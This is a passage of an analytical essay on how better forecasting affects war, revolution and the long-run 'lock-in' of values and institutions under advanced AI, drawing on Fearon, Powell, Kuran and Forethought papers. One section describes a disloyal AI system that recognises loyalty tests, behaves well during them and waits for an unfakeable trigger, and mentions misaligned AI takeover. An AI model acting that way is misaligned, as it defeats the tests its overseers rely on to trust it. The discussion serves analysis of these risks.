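Agreement about who would win may not prevent a war, because a government also needs to know how badly its rival wants to avoid one. In the earlier case, where both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6, suppose that A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows only that war would cost B between 0 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. If A demands 0.6, B will accept. If A demands 0.7, B will fight if its cost is below 0.1, so the risk of war is one in three. But the larger demand is worth slightly more to A on average (0.63 against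 0.60), so a sensible government would take the risk.

A forecaster who told A exactly what war would cost B would prevent this war at B's expense. If the cost was 0.3, A would demand 0.9 instead of 0.7. B therefore has good reason to hide its fear of war and exaggerate its willingness to fight, which makes its ordinary diplomatic statements hard to believe. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect on German leaders. A forecaster with no stake in the quarrel might have been more convincing.

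War is complicated enough that two general staffs can study the same armies and reach different conclusions, and better forecasting would help most with disagreements of this kind. Fearon suggests that these disagreements may matter more than secrets about military strength. If such secrets were often important, leaders who found a rival unexpectedly firm in a crisis should have inferred that it was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case in which they did.

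### When the forecast is the reason to attack

A forecast that both sides believe can also start a war. A country that expects to become much weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Historians call this a preventive war, as distinct from a pre-emptive war, which is an attack on an enemy who seems about to strike. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how preventive war can happen between governments that know everything relevant about each other.

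Suppose the disputed territory yields benefits worth 1 every year for ever, and both countries value a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now. The territory is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 1. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year, but both countries correctly forecast that it will fall to 0.3 next year and stay there.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so B has to offer at least that much to keep the peace. B can let A have the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. From next year, however, B will be able to get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, and it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 4 for A. The best offer that A can believe is therefore worth

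1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 4.6

and A attacks.

A different deal, in which A kept 60% of the territory for ever, would be better for both countries than war. A would get 6 and B would get 4, whereas a war now gives them 5 and 3. But B would gain by breaking the deal once it was stronger. A knows this and cannot trust B to keep the deal, so the deal fails. Powell and Fearon call this a commitment problem.

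A more accurate forecaster could not prevent this war, because neither side has made a mistake. If nobody had foreseen the change, A would have had no reason to attack this year, and next year it would have been too weak to gain much by fighting. Fearon writes that preventive wars happen partly because the two sides agree about their relative strength. Van Evera also accepts, in his lecture notes on misperception, *What Were They Thinking?*, that countries sometimes stay at peace because they don't realise how insecure they are. However, he thinks mistakes more often make war likelier.

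In Powell's analysis, war follows if power shifts by more than the two countries would save by not fighting. B can get 3 by fighting this year or 6 by fighting next year, which is worth 5.4 today. That is a shift of 2.4, and they would save only 2. A slower shift would be safer. If A's chance of winning fell by 0.1 a year for three years, B could let A have everything for those three years and 40% afterwards. That is worth 5.6 to A, more than it would get by fighting, so A would keep the peace.

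B could also limit its own rise. If A's chance fell only to 0.35, B's best offer would be worth 5.05, which is just enough. By an old custom of European diplomacy, countries that gained territory let their rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets this as such a limit. A forecast that arrived years ahead would give governments time to arrange these limits.

Forecasts can also help when a shift in power comes from a decision to build new weapons. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that if everyone can see who is building weapons, the threat of attack deters countries from arming and nobody has to fight. When rivals can't see this, they may attack a country that isn't arming. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. An accurate forecast that both sides trusted would have removed the main public argument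 for that war.

The Second World War is a harder case for optimists about forecasting. During the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler partly because it did not know how much he wanted. According to Powell, war came as British leaders grew confident that Hitler wanted more than they were willing to concede. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." An accurate forecast in 1936 of Hitler's aims might well have started the war earlier. It might also have made the war much smaller, so delaying the war was not necessarily better.

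It is also hard to blame long civil wars on poor forecasts. Powell cites figures showing that 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do.

### How often wars come from mistakes

Nobody has a reliable count of the wars that better forecasts would have prevented. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, tried to measure misjudgement from the results of 79 large wars between states since 1815. They assumed that governments start wars to win, so a government that starts one and doesn't win has probably misjudged. Before 1900, the countries that started wars won over 70% of them. Since 1945 they have won 33%, and Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation now dominates decisions to go to war.

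If that is right, forecasters could do a lot of good, but the measure is crude. A government that correctly puts its chance of victory at 60% will still fail four times in ten. The measure also counts draws as failures, and more wars now end in draws. It ignores mistakes by the country under attack, so the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 looks well judged because Japan attacked and won, even though Russia's overconfidence helped to cause the war.

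Some leaders also start wars they don't expect to win. Many historians think Egypt's president Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 to create pressure for negotiations, knowing he couldn't defeat it. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would still have preferred to win, and that bad luck can't explain such a large fall in the success rate.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used the same databases to estimate how often countries attack because they fear an enemy's future actions or strength. He counted a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a country satisfied with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. Of the 79 wars, 15 (19%) met this definition. Including doubtful cases raised the figure to 33%, and his best estimate was 29%.

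These figures don't separate fear of an invasion next week from fear of a rival's growth over the next decade, because the databases don't record how imminent the threat was. The rule classes America's war in Vietnam as pre-emptive or preventive, and one database lists Poland as the country that started the Second World War. Lindley kept such anomalies because correcting only the ones he noticed could have biased the total.

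The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave a much higher figure, claiming that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But his claim covers only wars that happened, so it can't show how much the preventive motive raises the chance of war. *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) found that the motive was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Countries often accept decline peacefully, as Britain did when the United States overtook it.

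The First World War shows why any count of wars by cause depends on who classifies them. Some historians blame a deliberate German policy, and others blame false beliefs, such as an exaggerated faith in attacking first. The political scientist Jack Levy thinks that several governments wanted a small war but got a huge one. In Fearon's account, fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to take a risk, and they also misjudged how willing Russia and Britain were to fight. A better forecast would have corrected that misjudgement but left the fear in place, or even strengthened it.

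If most wars come from uncertainty, even a very good forecaster may struggle to predict individual wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The two governments can often see whatever an outside observer can see and allow for it when they negotiate, so the wars that still happen are the ones that surprised at least one of them. Economists have the same difficulty predicting recessions if the central bank prevents every one it can foresee. Preventive wars should be easier to forecast, because the shift in power that causes them is visible, but forecasting them would not stop them.

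### When only one side has the forecast

A government with a much better forecaster than its rival might prefer to keep its forecasts secret. Suppose state A's system discovers a weakness in state B's defences that raises A's chance of winning to 0.8, while B still thinks it is 0.4. A surprise attack is now worth 0.7 to A. If A instead shows B the forecast and demands a better deal, B can repair the weakness, which returns A's chance to 0.4. B would then give up no more than 0.5, so A does better by keeping the forecast secret and attacking.

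Japan was in a similar position in 1904. Its spies had given it a clear picture of Russia's forces in the region, and Fearon argues that Japan could not have explained how it planned to win without making victory less likely. A neutral forecaster would have faced a similar problem, because merely announcing that the two sides had equal odds would have warned the Russians that they had overlooked something.

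A secret forecast can also prevent a war if an overconfident government learns from it that the war would go badly. In early 2022 the Russian government seems to have expected Ukraine to collapse within days. An accurate private forecast might have changed the government's mind if someone had dared to show it to the president.

Forecasting becomes more dangerous if an attacker can use it to predict where the other side's forces will be, because that increases the advantage of striking first. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did, and that each country would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the territory by fighting. A will then leave B alone only if A gets more than 0.65 of the territory, while B will leave A alone only if A gets less than 0.55. No split meets both conditions, even though both countries would prefer many splits to a war.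 Weapons that favour the defender make deals easier to keep. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. Leaders who believed strongly in this advantage in 1914 had already been living at peace with the same weapons.

### Holmes, Moriarty and deliberate randomness

A country that fears being predicted can make some of its choices at random. A simple example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who favours heads will lose more often than not to an opponent who notices, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads at random half the time. Even a superhuman forecaster wins only half the games, on average, against an opponent who tosses the coin.

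The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that authoritative forecasts would defeat themselves, illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story. He used it in papers in 1928 and 1935, according to the economist Yasuhiro Sakai. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty is following on another train to kill him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee this and get off there too, so Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end.

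In 1944, Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem by letting both men choose at random. They gave Moriarty the following scores, which he tries to maximise and Holmes tries to minimise.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, Moriarty's average score is 0.4 × 100 = 40 if he goes to Dover and 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 if he gets off at Canterbury. Since both choices are equally good, he gains nothing by knowing the odds. By similar reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6. The two men then meet with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The 1944 book therefore describes Holmes as "48% dead" when his train leaves London, a line quoted in Scientific American's *The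 Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*. In the story, according to Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018), Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past.

A perfect forecaster could give Moriarty the correct odds for each station, but could not tell him which one Holmes will choose. The 60% forecast is self-consistent because hearing it gives Holmes no reason to change his plans. It is not much use, though, with an expected Brier score of 0.24 against 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. Holmes can stay this unpredictable by choosing at random, without having to outthink the forecaster as Scriven's contrarian did.

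Better forecasting still matters if people are bad at being random. If Holmes and other fugitives got off at Canterbury 70% of the time, a forecaster who noticed could send Moriarty there and raise Moriarty's average score from 40 to 55. As forecasters improve, their opponents have more reason to make their choices with real dice.

Randomness can help keep the peace by protecting the weapons that deter an attack. Suppose a forecaster narrows the position of each of ten nuclear submarines to two equally likely places, and the attacker can strike only one place per submarine. The chance of destroying all ten is then 1 in 1,024. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because defenders can use decoys and randomise,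 and the attacker can't test the plan beforehand. But randomness doesn't protect a submarine from sensors that can find it wherever it goes.

A government can randomise its patrol routes but not the size of its economy. Superhuman forecasters might therefore remain uncertain about tonight's troop movements while becoming very good at predicting which country will be stronger in ten years. The long-range forecasts are the ones that can give a declining country a reason to attack.

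### Forecasting the AI race

AI itself may soon cause a large shift in power, so forecasts of AI progress could affect the risk of war. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far ahead a rival is. If so, a faster and more open race might be safer, and advanced AI could also improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. This argument supports a shared forecast if governments would otherwise fight because of a mistake.

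But in an open race, a country could also see that it was about to fall permanently behind. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to this race and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger. A leading country might sincerely promise not to exploit its superiority, but its rivals would have no way to enforce the promise later. In the earlier example, B's promise to leave A 60% of the territory failed for the same reason.

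Governments might also attack because of a false forecast. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike was technically impossible. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make a preventive attack more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, which discusses RAND research on the subject, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Experts would normally want to tell governments how much AI could change the world, but by the newsletter's reasoning, doing so could raise the risk of war. Keeping quiet would also be risky, since governments that learned the truth late would have less time to negotiate.

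Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of preventive action as a deterrent. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a country that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This threat could work like the one in Debs and Monteiro's argument, but only if rivals can tell which projects are dangerous. They would have to judge from partial evidence, since a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a missile site. If they mistakenly sabotaged a harmless project, they might start the conflict they wanted to avoid.

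AI will probably help governments hide things as well as find them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception, among other purposes. Two countries could therefore both have much better forecasters than they do today and still disagree about who would win a war, because each had also become better at misleading the other.

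Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparations that would help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, such as making its AI systems more resilient. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack because of a forecast that the breakthrough was near.

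## What this implies for claims of a permanent, stable future

A country that won the AI race outright would have no rivals left to fear, and some writers think it could fix the world's laws or values for longer than humans have existed. In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill names better prediction as one source of stability. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, and he thinks most of that reduction will come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

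Some parts of this argument depend on forecasting how people will behave, so it matters that people react to forecasts. Other parts would work without any forecasting.

### How an AI-run institution could last

MacAskill relies heavily on Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal, from protecting democracy to enforcing one religion, for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

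The institution would have to preserve its goals exactly. A constitution records only what its drafters thought to write down, but an AGI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders could apply their views to new ones. Its owners could prevent copying errors by keeping several copies and using the version most of them share. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next check, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the owners would store them far apart so that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

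The AI systems that do the institution's work might still depart from its stored goals, because they have to learn about a changing world and that learning might change their own goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting these systems often and having less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned most. For an important decision, the institution could restart several copies of the original AGI, brief each one differently and check whether they agree. If a particular argument kept changing their conclusions, the institution could keep it from them. If the risk of change still seemed too high, the institution could even stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

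A permanent regime would also have to survive its enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it, and coups and revolutions have brought down many governments from within. Loyal AI systems could run the army and the economy without anybody else's cooperation, and there could be enough of them to watch every citizen full-time. They would also never die and leave power to a successor with different ideas. That may matter less than it seems, since the paper cites one estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

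These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and that its builders have solved the alignment problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. They consider their arguments about storage and enemies solid, but are less sure that they have thought of every way an AI's goals could drift.

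They define lock-in as a sharp fall in the range of likely long-run outcomes, where an outcome is likely if an imaginary observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours would expect it. Nobody in the society hears this observer's forecasts, so they can't affect what happens. The skill of a society's own forecasters therefore doesn't show whether it is locked in. MacAskill adds that a locked-in society could still go through endless booms and busts, as long as it could never leave that pattern.

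In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortal rulers would keep the same values. He points out that nations, firms and clubs outlive their members but often change their values greatly, and that software is immortal too, yet its values often change and it steadily decays. The best reply is that the institution could consult the original AGI instead of relying on long life, whereas no club can consult its dead founders. But the original AGI would need a briefing on everything that had happened since, and after a thousand years of new technology, its answer might depend heavily on who wrote the briefing. Comparing several briefings would reduce this problem but not remove it.

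### Which steps depend on forecasts

Finnveden and colleagues assume AI of roughly human ability and say that superintelligence doesn't seem important to their argument. So superhuman forecasting can't be essential to it. The table shows where MacAskill's wider argument relies on forecasts of how people or AI systems will behave, and what could go wrong when they react to those forecasts.

| Step | Does it rely on such forecasts? | Possible effect of reactions |
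| --- | --- | --- |
| Store goals without errors | No | None |
| Keep copies in many places | No | None |
| Defeat rebels by overwhelming force | Very little | Rebels look for an attack too fast to stop |
| Keep AI systems loyal | Yes, because tests must predict later behaviour | A disloyal system behaves well during tests |
| Avoid leaders' mistakes | Yes | Opponents adapt to the leaders' plans |
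| Turn short-term power into long-term power | Yes | Opponents act while they still can |

An institution with overwhelming force can usually wait for a revolt to start and then defeat it. The exception is an attack that could destroy every copy at once, because any response would come too late. On this point, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because centralised power might make a single hack disastrous everywhere.

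Testing AI systems for loyalty is the most vulnerable step. A test result is a forecast of what a system will do later, and a disloyal system that recognises the test has reason to make the forecast wrong. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which language models appeared cooperative during evaluation while pursuing other aims outside it. Finnveden and colleagues answer that testers as clever as the system could spot any clue that would reveal the test, and might be able to read the system's intentions from its internal workings. But a system could wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. They therefore propose supervising a system whenever it meets such an unprecedented input.

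The institution can also keep its testers as capable as the systems they test by never improving its AI, but then it would not get better forecasters. To get them, it could improve its AI in small steps and have many testers check each new system, but this is riskier than not improving the AI at all.

MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" also depends on forecasts. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Whether they can stay in power for ever depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves with each period after that, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10%, they will eventually lose power, although they still have a 12% chance of lasting through 20 periods, or about ten million years.

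An observer could hardly tell these cases apart at the start, because the leaders would have an 83% chance of surviving the first three periods in one case and 73% in the other. The risk in each period also depends on the leaders' opponents, who can see their chances shrinking and may fight early, as a declining country does when it starts a preventive war. An accurate public forecast that the leaders were about to become unbeatable could therefore provoke the revolt that stops them.

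### Why fewer mistakes need not lead to convergence

Even if AI removed every mistake from politics and economics, leaving people nothing to correct, that wouldn't determine where a society ends up or whether it stops changing.

Normal business and a run are both equilibria for a sound bank. Trivedi and colleagues think most coordination problems likewise have several stable outcomes, some much better than others. Small details, such as how quickly a company releases an AI system, may determine which outcome a society reaches, and the society may then be unable to leave a bad one.

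The best arrangement can also change as technology does. Suppose that new inventions move the best way of organising an economy by 10 units a year, and that each year people close half the gap between their current arrangement and the best one. They will end up 10 units behind. If better forecasts let them close 80% of the gap each year, they will be only 2.5 units behind, but the way they organise the economy will still change by 10 units a year. With perfect forecasts they would never be behind, and society would change as fast as technology did.

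MacAskill can reply that technology will one day stop changing, once a society has discovered essentially everything it could. He calls this point technological maturity. He expects AI to bring it much closer and thinks new inventions will become rarer well before then. If he is right, technological maturity would end this source of change even if forecasts were no better than today's. But a society can keep changing after that, even if nobody makes a mistake.

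Imagine a country with three equally populous regions, North, Coast and Hills. The government has £300 million to divide between them each term, and a region votes for whichever party offers it more. The governing party has to stand on its current budget, while the opposition may choose any of these three:

| Budget | North | Coast | Hills | Loses to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | £200m | £0 | £100m | Green |
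| Green | £0 | £100m | £200m | Blue |
| Blue | £100m | £200m | £0 | Red |

Both parties can predict every vote. If the government has the red budget, the opposition can win only with the green one, which gives Coast and Hills £100 million more each. At the next election, the party that has just lost wins with the blue budget, then its rival wins with the red one, and the cycle repeats for ever. The government falls at every election, although each party has made its best possible choice. More choices wouldn't end the cycle, because an opposition can always take money from one region and share it between the other two.

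A forecaster could predict all these results centuries ahead. Over three terms each region gets £300 million, the same as from an equal split every term. Any region that dislikes the swings would therefore gain from a law that fixed equal shares, provided the next majority couldn't repeal it. The country already has enough information to see why it needs a binding rule to stop the cycle.

### A ruler with private forecasts

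A dictator can avoid much of the trouble with public forecasts by keeping them secret, so that people don't react to them directly. But people still react to arrests, bribes and new laws, and they have good reason to hide what they think.

The economist Timur Kuran calls this habit preference falsification and built a theory of revolutions on it. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) gives examples of uprisings that surprised people who had excellent information and much to lose. In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The Shah fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious."

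In Kuran's model, people gain from being seen on the stronger side but dislike lying about their views. Let x be a person's private opinion, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition. Let S be the share of society they expect to back the opposition openly. They will join the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the social rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. The rewards for joining a side grow with its support, so each person who changes sides makes it easier for the next.

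For example, suppose a country consists of 20 equal groups. One always protests, two will join once 10% of the country is protesting, and the other 17 will join at 15%, 20%, 25% and so on, up to 95%. At first only 5% protest, and the government looks secure. Then a rise in bread prices makes one of the two 10% groups slightly angrier, so that it will join at 5%. That brings the protest to 10%, so the other 10% group joins, and each group that joins triggers the next until everyone is protesting. A secret poll might have found that nearly everybody disliked the government both before and after the price rise. To foresee the revolution, the ruler needed to know how many people had to be protesting before each group would join.

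People may not know this about themselves until the moment comes. Kuran later explained the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 in the same way, arguing that people who hid their hatred of the regime misled even themselves about the chance of a successful uprising. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, he says that revolutions would not surprise us "If people's preferences were written on their foreheads". Even then, the event that starts one might be hard to predict. The Tunisian street vendor whose death set off the Arab Spring was not the first to set himself on fire in protest, but someone filmed it and the film spread.

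AI could make hidden opinions much easier to find. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper, and that surveillance feeds predictive policing, which lets governments repress people before they act. In the example, the ruler could prevent the revolution by arresting the group that always protests. But people who learn what leads to an arrest will stop doing it in view of the cameras, just as tax cheats change tricks when they see what attracts an audit. The ruler's records may also become misleading, because nobody can tell which of the arrested people would have rebelled.

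The strongest answer to Kuran doesn't depend on predicting revolts at all. In his model, the opposition's power is the sum of everyone's public support, weighted by how much each person matters:

Y = Σ wᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for someone who openly supports the opposition and 0 for someone who supports the government, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. An army officer in the capital has a larger weight than a farmer in a remote village. If loyal AI systems did 98% of the work that keeps a government in power, the whole population would have a combined weight of only 0.02. Every citizen could change sides overnight and Y would still rise only to 0.02. The revolution might surprise the ruler completely and fail anyway.

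*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer supporters, and that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI than from humans. MacAskill further suggests that a future dictator might design citizens, most of whom would be AI, to like the regime. There would then be no hidden dislike for a forecaster to miss.

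This answer assumes that the ruler can solve the alignment problem. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. A government can't frighten or torture an AI agent into obedience, and if AI also takes people's jobs, the government will have more angry citizens to deal with. These are good reasons to doubt that today's dictatorships will use AI to make themselves permanent. But if their AI systems escape control, Finnveden and colleagues think the more likely result is that misaligned AI takes over, so politics as we know it may not survive either.

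### Rivals with equally good forecasters

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he argues that technology could greatly reduce the effects of death, new generations, natural disasters and weak government control, but that a government with total control at home could still be attacked from outside. He admits that his treatment of lock-in is thin and that he is far from confident in it.

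If rival societies have equally good forecasters, none can count on the others' mistakes. But they may still try to stay unpredictable, race for new weapons or fight because power is shifting. Foresight also doesn't stop one society from growing faster than another and gradually replacing it.

Hanson thinks people who discuss lock-in often confuse two ways in which values could stop changing. One ruling power could impose its values on everyone, or competition could continue until the values that most help their holders spread were the most common. The ruling power needs loyal enforcers, whereas competition can work without anybody planning or foreseeing its effect. Suppose that 1% of societies put growth above everything else and double in size every century relative to the rest. After ten centuries they will make up about 91% of the total, even if every society had perfect forecasts from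 the start and most disliked the result.

Karnofsky distinguishes three kinds of long-run future. In the first, governments lock in whatever they choose. In the second, competition never ends but has a predictable winner, such as aggressive beings that do little except gather resources. In the third, the future stays truly open, perhaps because people have acted to keep it so. Competition could make the distant future easier to predict while daily life remained violent and insecure.

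Readers of MacAskill's summary on LessWrong, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, raise another objection to lock-in. They argue that being able to redesign minds could speed up change, and that anyone who fixed their values for ever would lose to rivals who could still adapt. The best reply is that goals can stay fixed while methods change. An AI whose only fixed goal was to spread one religion could still adopt any new weapon, business plan or scientific theory that helped. Finnveden and colleagues think that if AI can pursue any goal equally well, fixed values would put it at only a small competitive disadvantage. The objection is stronger if AI systems resemble humans, who can't easily separate what they want from what they have learned.

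Competition might also end without one side conquering the world. Under defence-dominance, defence is so much easier than attack that each power can keep what it has. MacAskill thinks the settlement of space might create this condition, because star systems could be so hard to conquer that whoever claimed them first might hold them indefinitely. In the past, attackers have always found ways to overcome defences such as castles and trenches. Countries that felt safe today could therefore fear that an invention in 50 years' time would defeat their defences, and a forecast of such an invention might tempt them to attack first. Defence-dominance would be reliably permanent only if nothing important remained to be invented.

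AI might also help rivals make binding agreements. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, and MacAskill imagines two countries whose armed forces consist of AI that obeys the same treaty. This would address the commitment problem that better forecasts leave unsolved. The declining country in the earlier example could accept 60% of the territory permanently, because its rival's army would refuse to break the deal. Each side would have to inspect the other's AI and be sure that the other had no hidden second army, which nobody can yet do.

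Some of these writers think lock-in is likely eventually, even if it is unlikely in any one century, because a society that stays open can still lock itself in later but may never be able to undo it. If the chance of lock-in is 1% a century, the cumulative chance reaches 63% after 10,000 years. But the chance per century could fall as people learn to guard against lock-in. If it halved every century, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 2%. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a world in which lock-in had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised in at least a minimal way. That may be so, but it makes their conclusion close to true by definition, and it gives no reason to expect the lasting institutions or values that most people associate with a stable future.

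Efforts to keep the future open also carry a risk. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend perhaps centuries debating what it values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to protect this debate and restrain competition could also impose its own values. He thinks values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition alone.

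### One forecaster that everyone trusts

A society could also settle because everybody follows the same public forecaster. Suppose the world is choosing between two digital currencies, and each is useful only if most other people use it. A trusted AI system announces that the first will win. Shops start to accept it, banks build their systems around it, and 30 years later nearly every contract depends on it. The forecast was accurate, but the opposite forecast would have been accurate too, and the world may have settled on the worse currency.

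This may be the clearest case of forecasting leading to something like lock-in. Either currency could have won before the announcement, and hardly anyone had a reason to switch afterwards. But this only required people to trust the forecast, not superhuman knowledge of money. A system that had learned to steer events might have chosen the currency whose success was easier to predict.

Forecasts would probably have less influence on people's values. The effect in the opinion-poll experiment described earlier was far too weak to bring everyone to one view, although the experiment may be a poor guide to people who have grown up taking advice from the same AI every day. Trivedi and colleagues cite evidence that different language models tend to give similar answers and already influence how people use language.

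They also doubt that people would accept decisions just because a forecaster had correctly predicted the consequences. In an open society, people expect to be able to challenge important decisions and to add information that only they have. If an AI system ignored them, they might stop cooperating, and an outcome that depended on their cooperation would not last. This objection applies to a forecaster that relies on trust, though a dictator with an army of loyal machines could ignore it.

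Relying on one forecaster is also risky because no independent system would catch its subtle mistakes. A second forecaster would provide a check, but if half the world believed one system's forecast about the currencies and half believed the other's, both currencies might survive, and neither forecast would come true.
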